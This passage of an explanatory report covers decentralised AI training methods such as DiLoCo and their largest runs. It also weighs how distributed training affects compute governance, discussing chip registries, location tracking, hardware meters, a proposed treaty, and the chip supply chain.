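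Each batch would take about 4.8 seconds to process, and Epoch AI wanted the exchange to add no more than 5%, or about a quarter of a second. Light travels 4,800 km of fibre in 24 thousandths of a second, so distance uses little of that time. Sending the changes for a model with 72 trillion parameters in the time left requires 6 petabits a second between neighbouring sites, 100 million times the speed of the home connection above.

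Such a network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the roughly $90 billion needed to build the data centres. In the worst case, a 100-day training run would take five days longer. The run would use 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100 times as much as Grok 4, which was the largest run when Epoch AI made the estimate.

Companies have already tried parts of this. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 km apart. Still, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses until they need more than about 10 gigawatts. Long cables need permits and can fail, and a future training method might need to send more data than they can carry. The run would still be large when split, as the smallest of the 23 sites would draw 300 megawatts.

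### How DiLoCo works

Participants on ordinary internet connections have to send far less data. The best-known method is DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication training), which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for many steps, perhaps 100, without contacting the others.
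3. Each site subtracts the weights it started with from the weights it ended with, which gives the accumulated change.
4. The sites send each other only these changes and average them.
5. Each site applies an "outer update" to the starting weights. It adds the average change and also part of the movement from earlier rounds, which is called momentum.
6. All the sites now have the same weights again and begin the next round.

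Suppose one weight starts at 0.50. After 100 steps it is 0.58 at site A and 0.52 at site B, so the changes are +0.08 and +0.02 and the average is +0.05. Averaging alone would give 0.55. If the weight also moved by +0.04 in the previous round and the sites carry half of that forward as momentum, the new value is 0.50 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.57. The developers found that momentum produced much better models than averaging alone.

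The result differs from that of ordinary training because each site's copy drifts towards its own data between exchanges. The developers could still run up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the data sent 500-fold. In the DeepSeek example, this would reduce the 5,000 years to about ten.

### Compressing the changes

Sites can shrink each exchange by rounding the weight changes to fewer bits, as people do with the weights of a finished model to fit it on a gaming graphics card. They can also send only the largest changes. Both methods lose information, and a weight that needs many small changes in the same direction might never get any of them.

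Error feedback solves much of this problem by having each site save the changes it didn't send and add them to the next round's changes. In this invented example, a site has four weights and sends only the largest change each round.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in round 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Sent | 0.9 | | | |
| Saved for later | 0 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
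| Change in round 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Change plus saved amount | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Sent | | 0.7 | | |
| Saved for later | 0.1 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

The other sites receive the first change to weight 2 one round late, but they do receive it.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used an aggressive version of this for the largest decentralised run published by March 2026. From each block of 4,096 changes, a participant sent only the 64 largest. Each took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position in the block, so a block needed

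64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits

which is about 146 times less. Participants also exchanged data only once every 30 steps, so they sent roughly 4,400 times less than in ordinary training. The saved amounts shrank by 5% each round, so old leftovers gradually lost their influence.

### Exchanging data without stopping work

In basic DiLoCo, the chips sit idle while the sites exchange their changes. The company Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train its model INTELLECT-1 in 2024. Training alternated between about 38 minutes of work and an exchange that took 7 minutes according to Epoch AI and 8.3 minutes according to Lidin and colleagues. By either figure, the chips were idle for about a sixth of the time.

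A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into pieces and exchanges one piece at a time while the chips keep training. The updates arrive a few steps late, which does little harm if the delay is short. Spreading out the exchange also lowers the peak connection speed that sites need. When the updates are rounded to 4 bits, the method needs about one-hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training.

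The sites still have to keep pace with each other. The usual exchange is only as fast as its slowest link, and one broken link can abort it (Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026, *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*). In one of their alternatives, the sites average the previous round's weights in the background while they train. At the end of the round, they pair up at random and each pair averages its latest changes. One such exchange removes roughly half of the disagreement between sites (measured as squared distance from the average), and a failed link affects only one pair. On models of up to about a billion parameters, training results were comparable to DiLoCo's, and the chips spent much less time waiting.

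*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, April 2026) describes a Google system in which groups of chips, called learners, never wait for each other. A central program collects pieces of the model from whichever learners are ready, merges them and sends back the result. The merge gives more weight to learners that have processed more data since the last one. If a learner breaks down, the others carry on, and it catches up when it returns.

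The team compared training with eight learners to ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion parameters and found about the same quality. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8% on language tests with eight learners and 70.1% with ordinary training. The team also simulated failures in a cluster of 1.2 million chips, though its real experiments used only thousands. Each simulated chip failed once a year, so one failed somewhere in the cluster every 26 seconds. Ordinary training did useful work 58% of the time, even when it could continue with fewer chips, compared with 88% for the eight learners.

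With a mix of old and new chips, the system lost 16% of its working time when it waited for all eight learners. When it went ahead as soon as one was ready, it lost no time, but its average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. A short grace period, in which slower learners could still join, raised the score to 37.0, still with no lost time.

These results matter most to companies that own large, reliable clusters. They show that a company can use chips of different ages in different places without much loss of quality, at least for small models. The system ran on Google's own chips and network, so the results don't show how well the method would work for strangers with slow connections.

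### Splitting the model between participants

DiLoCo requires every site to hold the entire model, and training a model takes more memory than running it. Someone with a single gaming card therefore can't help train a large model.

Pluralis Research instead gives each participant a few of the model's layers. The first participant processes some text with its layers and sends the intermediate results to the next, and so on through the last layer. The corrections then travel back the other way. Participants have to communicate more often, because data passes between them for every small batch, but communication grows more slowly than computing as models get larger. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data that passes between participants and quadruples the computing each one does. Pluralis also trains the model to compress its intermediate results, which cuts the data about a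 hundredfold.

Avraham and colleagues used this approach for Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model that the company trained over 40 days in 2026. They divided the model into seven stages, with several computers working on each. About 330 computers took part, most of them with consumer graphics cards, and participants joined 669 times and left 607 times. Separate programs sent each batch along the fastest available route and skipped any computer that had dropped out. The system did 63% as much training per unit of computing power as a data centre with H100s, and the model's loss stayed close to that of a comparison model trained in the normal way.

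Because each participant has only part of the model, nobody needs to have all the weights. Somebody could still collect them by leaving and rejoining until they had seen every stage. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, propose to prevent this by regularly changing the stages in ways that cancel out. Suppose one stage multiplies a number by 3 and the next by 5, so together they multiply it by 15. If the first stage doubles its multiplier to 6 and the second halves its own to 2.5, together they still multiply by 15. But somebody who combines the old first stage with the new second one gets 3 × 2.5 = 7.5.

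The real method does the same with large tables of random numbers. In tests on two models of about a billion parameters or fewer, 10,000 such changes barely affected the answers. An attacker who tried to repair a mismatched set of stages with further training needed at least 60% of the data required to train the model from scratch. The researchers want to keep the weights private so that participants can charge for using the model and share the income. Decentralised training therefore doesn't have to produce an open-weight model, although most projects so far have published theirs.

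### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread

In reinforcement learning, much of the computing goes into producing the model's attempts at tasks, which is inference. A computer needs only the current weights and a task to do this, and it doesn't have to communicate with other computers while it works. The finished attempt is text, which is far smaller than a set of weight changes.

Each computer needs regular copies of the updated weights, but it can keep working with a version two to five updates old instead of waiting for the latest one. Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 machines produced the attempts used to improve QwQ-32B, an open-weight model. Prime Intellect also discarded groups of attempts that were all equally good or bad, because the model could learn nothing from comparing them. As a result, the scattered machines did four times as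 much computing as the chips that updated the weights.

INTELLECT-2 is the largest decentralised reinforcement learning run that Epoch AI found. Its developer, Prime Intellect, started from a model that a well-funded company had already pretrained, and others could do the same with today's much better open-weight models. Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, centrally, so even a company that specialises in decentralised training doesn't always think it worthwhile.

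### The largest decentralised runs

Training takes roughly 6 FLOP for each parameter and token, because processing a token takes about two operations per parameter and working out the corrections takes about four more. For INTELLECT-1, this gives

6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion = 6 × 10²² FLOP

The same rule gives the other figures in the table. Consilience is a model from Nous Research, another decentralised training company.

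| Run | Year | Parameters | Training data (tokens) | FLOP | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 approved sites, with 112 H100s |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants only |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 at a time, at least 70 in all |
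| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 computers |

Covenant-72B is the largest of the four and used about a fortieth of the computing that went into GPT-4. Pluralis-8B came later but was smaller. By the arithmetic used earlier for GPT-4, about 25 H100s could have done the computing for Pluralis-8B in 40 days.

Anyone could help train Covenant-72B, so the organisers had to guard against participants who submitted junk or copied others' work. A checking program tested whether each participant's changes improved the model's predictions on a small sample of text. Participants got a negative score if their changes helped more on other data than on the data they were supposed to have used. The program chose the best submissions each round, and a blockchain system rewarded the participants who sent them.

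Participants needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-centre chips newer than the H100. Each round consisted of 20 minutes of work and a 70-second exchange, so the chips were busy about 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues say that connections were limited to 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads, but at those speeds the exchange would take much longer than 70 seconds. After compression, each participant had about 2 GB to upload and up to 19 times as much to download from the others, so the downloads alone would take around ten minutes. The limits may really have been in megabytes a second, which would roughly fit the 70 seconds and would mean that participants needed connections eight times as fast.

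The next table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tests. MMLU consists of exam questions, HellaSwag requires choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, and WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what a word refers to. The last two models were trained in ordinary data centres.

| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (10 billion parameters) | 32.7 | 70.3 | 63.3 |
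| Consilience (40 billion) | 24.2 | 63.7 | 57.0 |
| Covenant-72B | 67.1 | 80.6 | 75.9 |
| LLM360 K2 (65 billion) | 65.5 | 82.9 | 76.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 65.6 | 84.3 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B did about as well as the two data-centre models and far better than the earlier decentralised ones. Consilience scored no better on MMLU than random guessing among four answers. Covenant-72B matched Llama 2, which came out in 2023, with a little over half the computing. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold every year, a leading company should have needed about a twentieth of Llama 2's computing by the time Covenant-72B was trained. The gap could come from the training method, the choice of data or less experienced developers. The comparison can't separate these causes because the models also learned from different text.

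### The cost of adding more sites

Decentralised training becomes less efficient as more sites join. Each site's copy of the model drifts in a slightly different direction, and some of the changes cancel out when the sites average them. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the computing, so a developer would need 1.5 times as many FLOP for the same result. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, then

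extra computing factor = 1.5^(log₈ of the number of sites)

This gives 2.25 for 64 sites and about 6 for 10,000. A developer could compensate by training for longer, but this would be a serious disadvantage against a company with one large data centre.

The formula may be too pessimistic. In 2026, Google used a better way of merging learners' changes and found hardly any loss with eight learners. It also reported that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow. But none of these experiments used thousands of sites, and Covenant-72B allowed only 20 participants to contribute to each round. Splitting the model, as Pluralis does, also reduces the number of full copies that have to agree.

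### Finding enough hardware

Epoch AI concludes that slow connections probably won't limit the size of decentralised runs any time soon. Starting from INTELLECT-1, it estimates that rounding the changes to 4 bits instead of 8 and sending only a quarter of them would allow a model eight times larger over the same connections. Larger models also need proportionally more data, so the run could use 8 × 8 = 64 times as much computing. Streaming would allow the model to double in size again, which would quadruple the computing. The resulting run would use about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to what GPT-4 needed.

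Covenant-72B supports the first step, because it was 7.2 times the size of INTELLECT-1. But its participants trained it on only slightly more data, so it used 8 times as much computing rather than 50 or 60. They had solved most of the communication problem but didn't have enough chips to take full advantage. Only 17 participants contributed to each round on average, and the organisers had to stretch the training schedule because fewer took part than planned. If every round ran as described, the run lasted about 80 days, while a cluster of 10,000 H100s could have done it in less than two days.

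In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs used about 1,000 times less computing than the largest frontier runs. They had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had recently grown about 5-fold. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year, and

log 1,000 ÷ log 4 ≈ 5 years

Epoch AI itself estimates that catching up would take five and a half years, until around the middle of 2031. It thought this unlikely in practice because participants would struggle to find enough hardware.

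Plenty of hardware exists. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in the world, while the largest single data centre had about 300,000, or less than 2%. Many of the rest must be idle at times, but their owners have no particular reason to lend them to strangers. Epoch AI therefore looked at two projects that had persuaded very large numbers of people to contribute:

- **Folding@home**, in which volunteers simulate proteins for medical research, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second at its peak. At that rate, a 100-day training run would use about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as GPT-4.
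- **Bitcoin** miners own about $30 billion of equipment. The machines are no use for training AI, but the same money would buy a gigawatt data centre, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Folding@home relied on volunteers, who could run separate simulations without fast connections to each other, while Bitcoin pays its miners. A decentralised AI project would probably also have to pay its participants to grow as large as these networks, which is why Pluralis is trying to keep its weights private and sell access.

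From these comparisons, Epoch AI suggests that decentralised runs could eventually use 50 to 5,000 times as much computing as in 2025, and that their rapid growth could last another three to six years. Those figures don't quite fit together, because at 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase would take only 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase 2.8 years. Either growth will slow down or participants will run out of hardware well before they catch up with the frontier.

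The decentralised runs published in 2026 suggest that growth has already slowed. The largest runs in Epoch AI's survey used up to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so another 20-fold increase would have brought the record to about 10²⁵ by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B used a twentieth of that and Pluralis-8B much less. A larger run may be under way, and two runs are too few to establish a trend. But if frontier runs kept growing fivefold over the same year, they are now several thousand times larger than the decentralised ones.

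A decentralised training run can matter without reaching the frontier. The computing needed for any given ability keeps falling, so a project the size of Folding@home could produce a model much better than GPT-4 without using more computing. Epoch AI expects such projects to follow the frontier at a moderate distance, which would limit the reach of rules enforced only at large data centres.

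## What distributed training does to monitoring and enforcement

To stop a training run, a regulator has to find it, identify who is responsible and get the chips switched off. This is fairly easy when the run fills one large data centre. It gets a little harder when one company splits a run between several large sites, and much harder when many independent participants train a model together.

### What a large cluster reveals

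The largest training runs of 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much electricity as 80,000 homes, as Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. Power companies meter that electricity, and infrared images can show the heat from an undeclared data centre, but neither shows what the chips are computing. If the owner rents out the chips, its billing records give a better indication, because they list chip type, hours used and network traffic. Ansari cites software that used such signals to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model.

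Even accurate detection software would raise mostly false alarms if few large computing jobs are AI training. If 20 of the 1,000 jobs a regulator checks are training, software that is right 95% of the time would flag 19 of those 20, but also 49 of the other 980. The regulator would still have to ask the customers what they were doing.

If a model were trained in one large data center, a regulator would know whom to ask to stop it. The data center's owner has permits, employees and bank accounts to lose and can cut the power, so one order is enough.

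### One company with several sites

Companies already train models across several data centres. Kryś and colleagues cite GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5. Each site is still easy to see. In Epoch AI's hypothetical plan for a run across 23 sites, the smallest would draw 300 megawatts. One company also owns or rents all the sites, and an order to its headquarters would stop the run.

With distributed training, a regulator can no longer judge the size of a run from one building. It has to ask the company or add up the chips the company has bought. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told the newsletter Transformer in 2025 that they thought this was manageable. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, only about a dozen companies owned enough computing power for a frontier model, even counting all their sites.

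A customer who splits a training run across several cloud companies is harder to spot because no single provider sees the whole run. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring when it is done to avoid a legal threshold. Providers could detect it by sharing records of their large customers. Because they are competitors, this would need a government scheme, which would give the state a list of who was renting what. Kryś and colleagues thought work on customer checks was moving too slowly.

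### Many independent participants

In decentralised training, the computers may be in homes, offices and small data centres in many countries.

| | One large data centre | One company, several large sites | Many independent participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power use and satellite pictures | Show a huge site | Show several large sites, but not that they are working together | May show nothing unusual |
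| Owner | One | One | Dozens or hundreds |
| Switching off | One order | One order | An order to the organisers, if there are any |

The decentralised projects described so far have been easy to find, because they recruited participants openly or published their results. They also had organisers. Companies such as Pluralis Research have staff and an address, and a government could order them to stop.

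Kryś and colleagues worry more about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers coordinate with each other and new ones can join without anyone's approval. The network keeps running if one computer drops out. Nobody had built a fully decentralised network of this kind by mid-2025, though some developers aimed to.

Such a network might also run the finished model. People usually need a data centre to run an open-weight model on a large scale, so a government can still put pressure on whoever operates it. A peer-to-peer network would remove that option too. If its participants also kept the weights split between them, as Pluralis wants, the police might find no complete copy to seize.

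None of this reduces the number of chips training requires, so Kryś and colleagues expect the richest companies to stay ahead and chip export controls to remain useful.

### MIRI's proposed treaty

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers think that AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²² FLOP. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

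Owners would have to keep any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 30% of their top speed, they would need almost seven years to reach the ban:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3) ≈ 210 million seconds

The limit also applies to chips in different places working on the same task. All four of the large decentralised runs described earlier used between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, so each would have needed approval. Because the participants had more than 16 H100-equivalents between them, they would also have had to move their computers into monitored buildings. In practice, this would end decentralised training on that scale.

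A limit on chips alone would not last. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third every year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five after one year, fewer than two after two, and less than one H100 after three. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research into better training methods. They say they dislike this part of their plan, but that without it ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous.

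The treaty's system for tracking chips, training runs and researchers would be very useful to an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave the most powerful technology ever built in the hands of between one and ten people. They propose safeguards such as shared international control and narrow legal powers. Their reply will persuade people who think superintelligence is close, whether they expect its developers to control it or lose control of it. To people who don't think it is close, the treaty offers a lot of surveillance for little benefit. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist, and suggest starting with smaller steps.

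In the MIRI study *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) found that a developer could train above the legal thresholds by spreading the work over sites too small to require registration, though the cost rises steeply near the frontier. Most proposed remedies involve monitoring the chips themselves.

### Registering chips instead of buildings

In a chip registry, the manufacturer gives each AI chip a number and records who bought it, and owners report when they sell or scrap one. *Part III* of a report for the British research agency ARIA (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes an international body that would list chip factories, AI chips and data centres. Registering new chips would be fairly simple because so few companies make advanced ones.

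Finding the chips that companies have already sold is much harder. Scher and colleagues want police and intelligence agencies to trace them through sales records, electricity use and inspections. They argue that the danger depends on the number of unregistered chips rather than their share of the total. If a registry missed only 1% of the world's roughly 15.7 million H100-equivalents, and somebody gathered the missing chips into one efficient cluster, that cluster could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about six hours. But the missing chips would belong to many owners, most of whom would have no interest in breaking the treaty.

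How much a chip registry intrudes on privacy depends on which chips it covers. A registry of data-centre chips would mostly list companies, but adding gaming cards would bring in millions of private individuals. Aarne and Petrie think that governments could probably leave those cards out. However, most of the computers that trained Pluralis-8B used consumer cards, so a registry limited to data-centre chips would not have included them. This gap matters little while models trained on such cards are small.

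An international registry is still a proposal. TechSpot reported in 2025 that BIS, the agency that enforces American chip export rules, had no information on where exported chips were.

### Counting memory as well as speed

Rules that define a large cluster by its computing speed or network speed work best for ordinary training. President Biden's executive order covered clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, and had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second. Because some training methods work over slow connections, network speed is a poor guide to whether a cluster can be used for large-scale training.

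MIRI's first draft had a similar weakness. In April 2026, *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* added a memory limit. A cluster with more than 1,280 GB of fast chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s, would need registration even if its chips were slow. A site that trains a full copy of a model must hold all of it in memory, so memory limits the size of model that each small site can work on.

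MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from a simulator that extrapolates from much smaller published experiments. An increase in cost seems right, though, because more sites mean more leases, deliveries and staff.

The memory limit would not require chipmakers to build anything new, since they already publish how much memory each chip has. The burden would fall on people who only run models. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1,400 GB at 4 bits each, so a hospital that ran the model on its own servers to keep patients' records private would have to move those servers into a monitored facility. For now, the limit exists only in MIRI's draft.

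### Checking where a chip is

A server can check a chip's location by timing how long the chip takes to answer a request with a signature that only it can produce. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second. If the reply arrives within 4 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 800 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 400 km from the server. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. Tim Fist, a former engineer quoted by TechSpot, says the method can show which country a chip is in.

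Engineers have already demonstrated chip tracking on Nvidia's H100s, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation. *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, a Tom's Hardware article, cites two sources who told Reuters that Google's parent company, Alphabet, uses something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft.

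The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require a way to track advanced chips that companies ship abroad. The draft would allow inspections, statements from the companies or electronic location signals. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer who co-sponsored the bill, says that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Still, the working demonstrations make Foster's account easy to believe.

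The bill is now close to becoming law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. He was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). That week Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the chips for US government audits.

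Country-level tracking can reveal a lot about a government or a company, though little about any individual. In 2025 China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about claims that its H20 chips could report their location and be shut down remotely (Schneier 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denied building any such backdoor. The suspicion is understandable, since Foster's original plan, as Reuters described it, would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, examined a later draft that postponed such measures until after a feasibility study. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that badly designed rules could make foreign buyers trust American chips less.

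Location checks would do more against smuggling than against distributed training, because they can show that a chip has moved to a forbidden country but not that a thousand chips in permitted countries are all training one model. Someone also has to follow up on the alerts, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* described BIS's resources in 2025 as extremely constrained.

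### Meters inside the chips

A meter counts a chip's operations wherever the chip is, so splitting a run between buildings doesn't hide any of the computing. But each chip does only a small part of a large run. An H100 running at 30% of its top speed performs about 10²² FLOP in a year, so training with 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than 10,000 such chip-years. Regulators would need readings from many chips and a way to know which of them had worked on the same model.

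The H100 already has counters, but its engineers intended them for debugging, so they would offer weak protection against an owner who wanted to falsify the readings. One proposal would spread 10,000 security circuits across each chip. Each circuit would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another proposal would put a separate guard processor in a sealed case with the AI chip to check everything that goes in or out.

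Countries that distrust each other would have to trust the same device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each design a guard processor and fit both to every chip, which would lock if the two disagreed. An international body could also take apart a random sample. If it tested one device in every thousand and somebody had tampered with 1,000 of them, the chance of finding at least one would be

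1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 3,000 altered devices, the chance would be 95%. Ansari argues that such hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because no design can make tampering impossible.

A meter that reports only the total amount of computation doesn't show what the owner computed. A chip that needs a licence to keep running leaves its owner with less control, because whoever issues the licences can switch it off. The European lawmakers who complained of an American "kill switch" after the June 2026 order would be unlikely to welcome one inside every chip. Nobody has a working prototype of a secure meter, according to an assessment that Ansari cites.

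### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Older methods, such as inspections, don't depend on chipmakers. Under MIRI's proposed treaty, the United States and China could inspect sites at random or because they suspected a violation. Evidence at one site might lead them to the others. Inspectors would need access to company and military buildings, and Scher and colleagues admit that sensitive information could leak. Governments would also have to be politically willing to demand inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets members demand an inspection of another member at short notice, but no member did so in its first 25 years.

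A large secret operation would need people to install and repair its machines, and MIRI's treaty would reward and protect those who reported one. That protection is hard to guarantee, because an engineer would probably have to flee the country before exposing a project backed by their own government. The treaty would also have states interview the researchers capable of advancing frontier AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are thousands or tens of thousands of them, which is few enough to watch. Watching them would help enforcement, though they would find it unpleasant.

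Rahman also suggests forensic accounting, since an operation on this scale has to pay for hardware, electricity and rent. Tax authorities and banks have long done this kind of work, and it needs no new technology. MIRI thinks these methods together make it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep a large distributed run secret. That seems plausible for a company, but a powerful state could punish its whistleblowers and control its own banks.

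### What decentralised training could be good for

Strict rules would also stop people from using decentralised training for ordinary, useful purposes. Universities often have only a few hundred AI chips each and could pool them to train models that none could train alone. Kryś and colleagues hope that shared ownership of models will keep a few companies and countries from controlling AI.

They also expect distributed training to make more private data available. Hospitals, for example, could keep their records and train a shared model by exchanging only changes to its weights. Those changes can still reveal something about the records, so the hospitals would need extra protection, but they would keep far more control than if they gave the records to an AI company.

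The claim about concentrated power is weaker so far. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed eight data-centre chips, which few individuals own. Pluralis's plan to charge for access to private weights would share the income among more people, but users would have less control than over an open-weight model.

### Whether to change the rules now

Heim and Pilz told Transformer that fears about distributed training were overstated, because hardware is scarce and expensive and a frontier run split between sites would still involve large buildings and long cables. Published runs support their view, since the largest decentralised ones are still thousands of times smaller than frontier runs. Epoch AI's Ege Erdil was less sure about reinforcement learning, which needs less communication between chips. He said researchers also understood it less well.

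The policy analyst Dean Ball expected trouble sooner. He argued in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (Hyperdimensional, autumn 2024) that almost everyone in AI had a reason to improve decentralised training: large companies short of electricity, start-ups and universities short of chips, and Chinese developers under export controls. Anyone who wanted to avoid a rule with a fixed threshold would then know what size to stay under. He was right about the incentives, and Google was still publishing better methods in 2026. But states have kept passing laws with compute thresholds, and there is no public sign that anyone has used decentralised training to avoid them.

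Ball and MIRI draw opposite conclusions from the same trend. MIRI wants to tighten control before the hardware spreads. Ball compares attempts at control to the war on drugs and thinks they would drive AI development out of sight. He would rather governments built institutions that can cope with AI they don't control. Kryś and colleagues take no side on whether decentralised AI is good overall. They suggest that if it stays well behind the frontier and defences keep up, governments may not need to intervene.

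Governments can adopt some of these measures without adopting all of them, because some are far more burdensome than others. Restricting research or monitoring home computers would be a drastic response to a problem that is still small, and governments could adopt such measures later if they had to. Recording who buys data-centre chips is cheap, but hard to do retrospectively. The chips can stay in use for years and change hands several times, so every year without a registry adds to the number that governments would later have to trace.

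## Advanced chips: a chokepoint that still binds

Developers who split a training run between many sites still need advanced chips, which have no known substitute. A few companies in the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea control the hardest steps in making them. Since October 2022 the US government has used this concentration to limit how much computing power Chinese companies can get. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

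### How an AI chip is made

Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies to manufacture them. Several companies can design a good AI chip, including Huawei, AMD and Google. Nvidia's advantage at the design stage comes largely from CUDA, the software that programmers use to run AI on its chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese equivalents as unstable, poorly documented and prone to bugs.

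A factory then prints the design onto a silicon disc, called a wafer, by projecting patterns of light. The wavelength limits how fine the pattern can be:

narrowest line ≈ 0.3 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

For difficult work, the narrowest line a lithography machine can print is typically about 0.3 times the wavelength of its light divided by its numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the machine can focus. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so a machine with an aperture of 0.33 can print lines about 12 nanometres wide. Older deep ultraviolet machines use 193-nanometre light with an aperture of 1.35, which gives about 43 nanometres.

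Only ASML makes EUV machines. Each one fires a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second to produce extreme ultraviolet light, and guides the light with mirrors because glass would absorb it. ASML and its suppliers needed decades to make this work, and only a handful of chipmakers buy the machines, so a second manufacturer would struggle to recover its costs. No Chinese company has received one, because the Dutch government won't license the export.

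SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, therefore uses deep ultraviolet machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, shifting the pattern slightly each time. Every extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million.

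Tiny defects ruin some of the chips on every wafer, and large chips suffer most:

share of working chips = e^(−chip area × defects per unit of area)

Huawei's Ascend 910C contains two pieces of silicon of about 6.65 cm² each. At an illustrative rate of 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of such pieces would work, compared with 45% of the roughly 4 cm² pieces in its successor, the Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei made the pieces smaller. A factory reduces its defects by making huge numbers of chips and tracing each fault, so TSMC, which has the most customers, learns fastest. A rival would have to spend tens of billions of dollars on a factory before it could start learning.

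The processor also needs memory that can supply data quickly enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this with a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor and connected to it by thousands of tiny wires. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce it in quantity.

### Why software can't replace a chip factory

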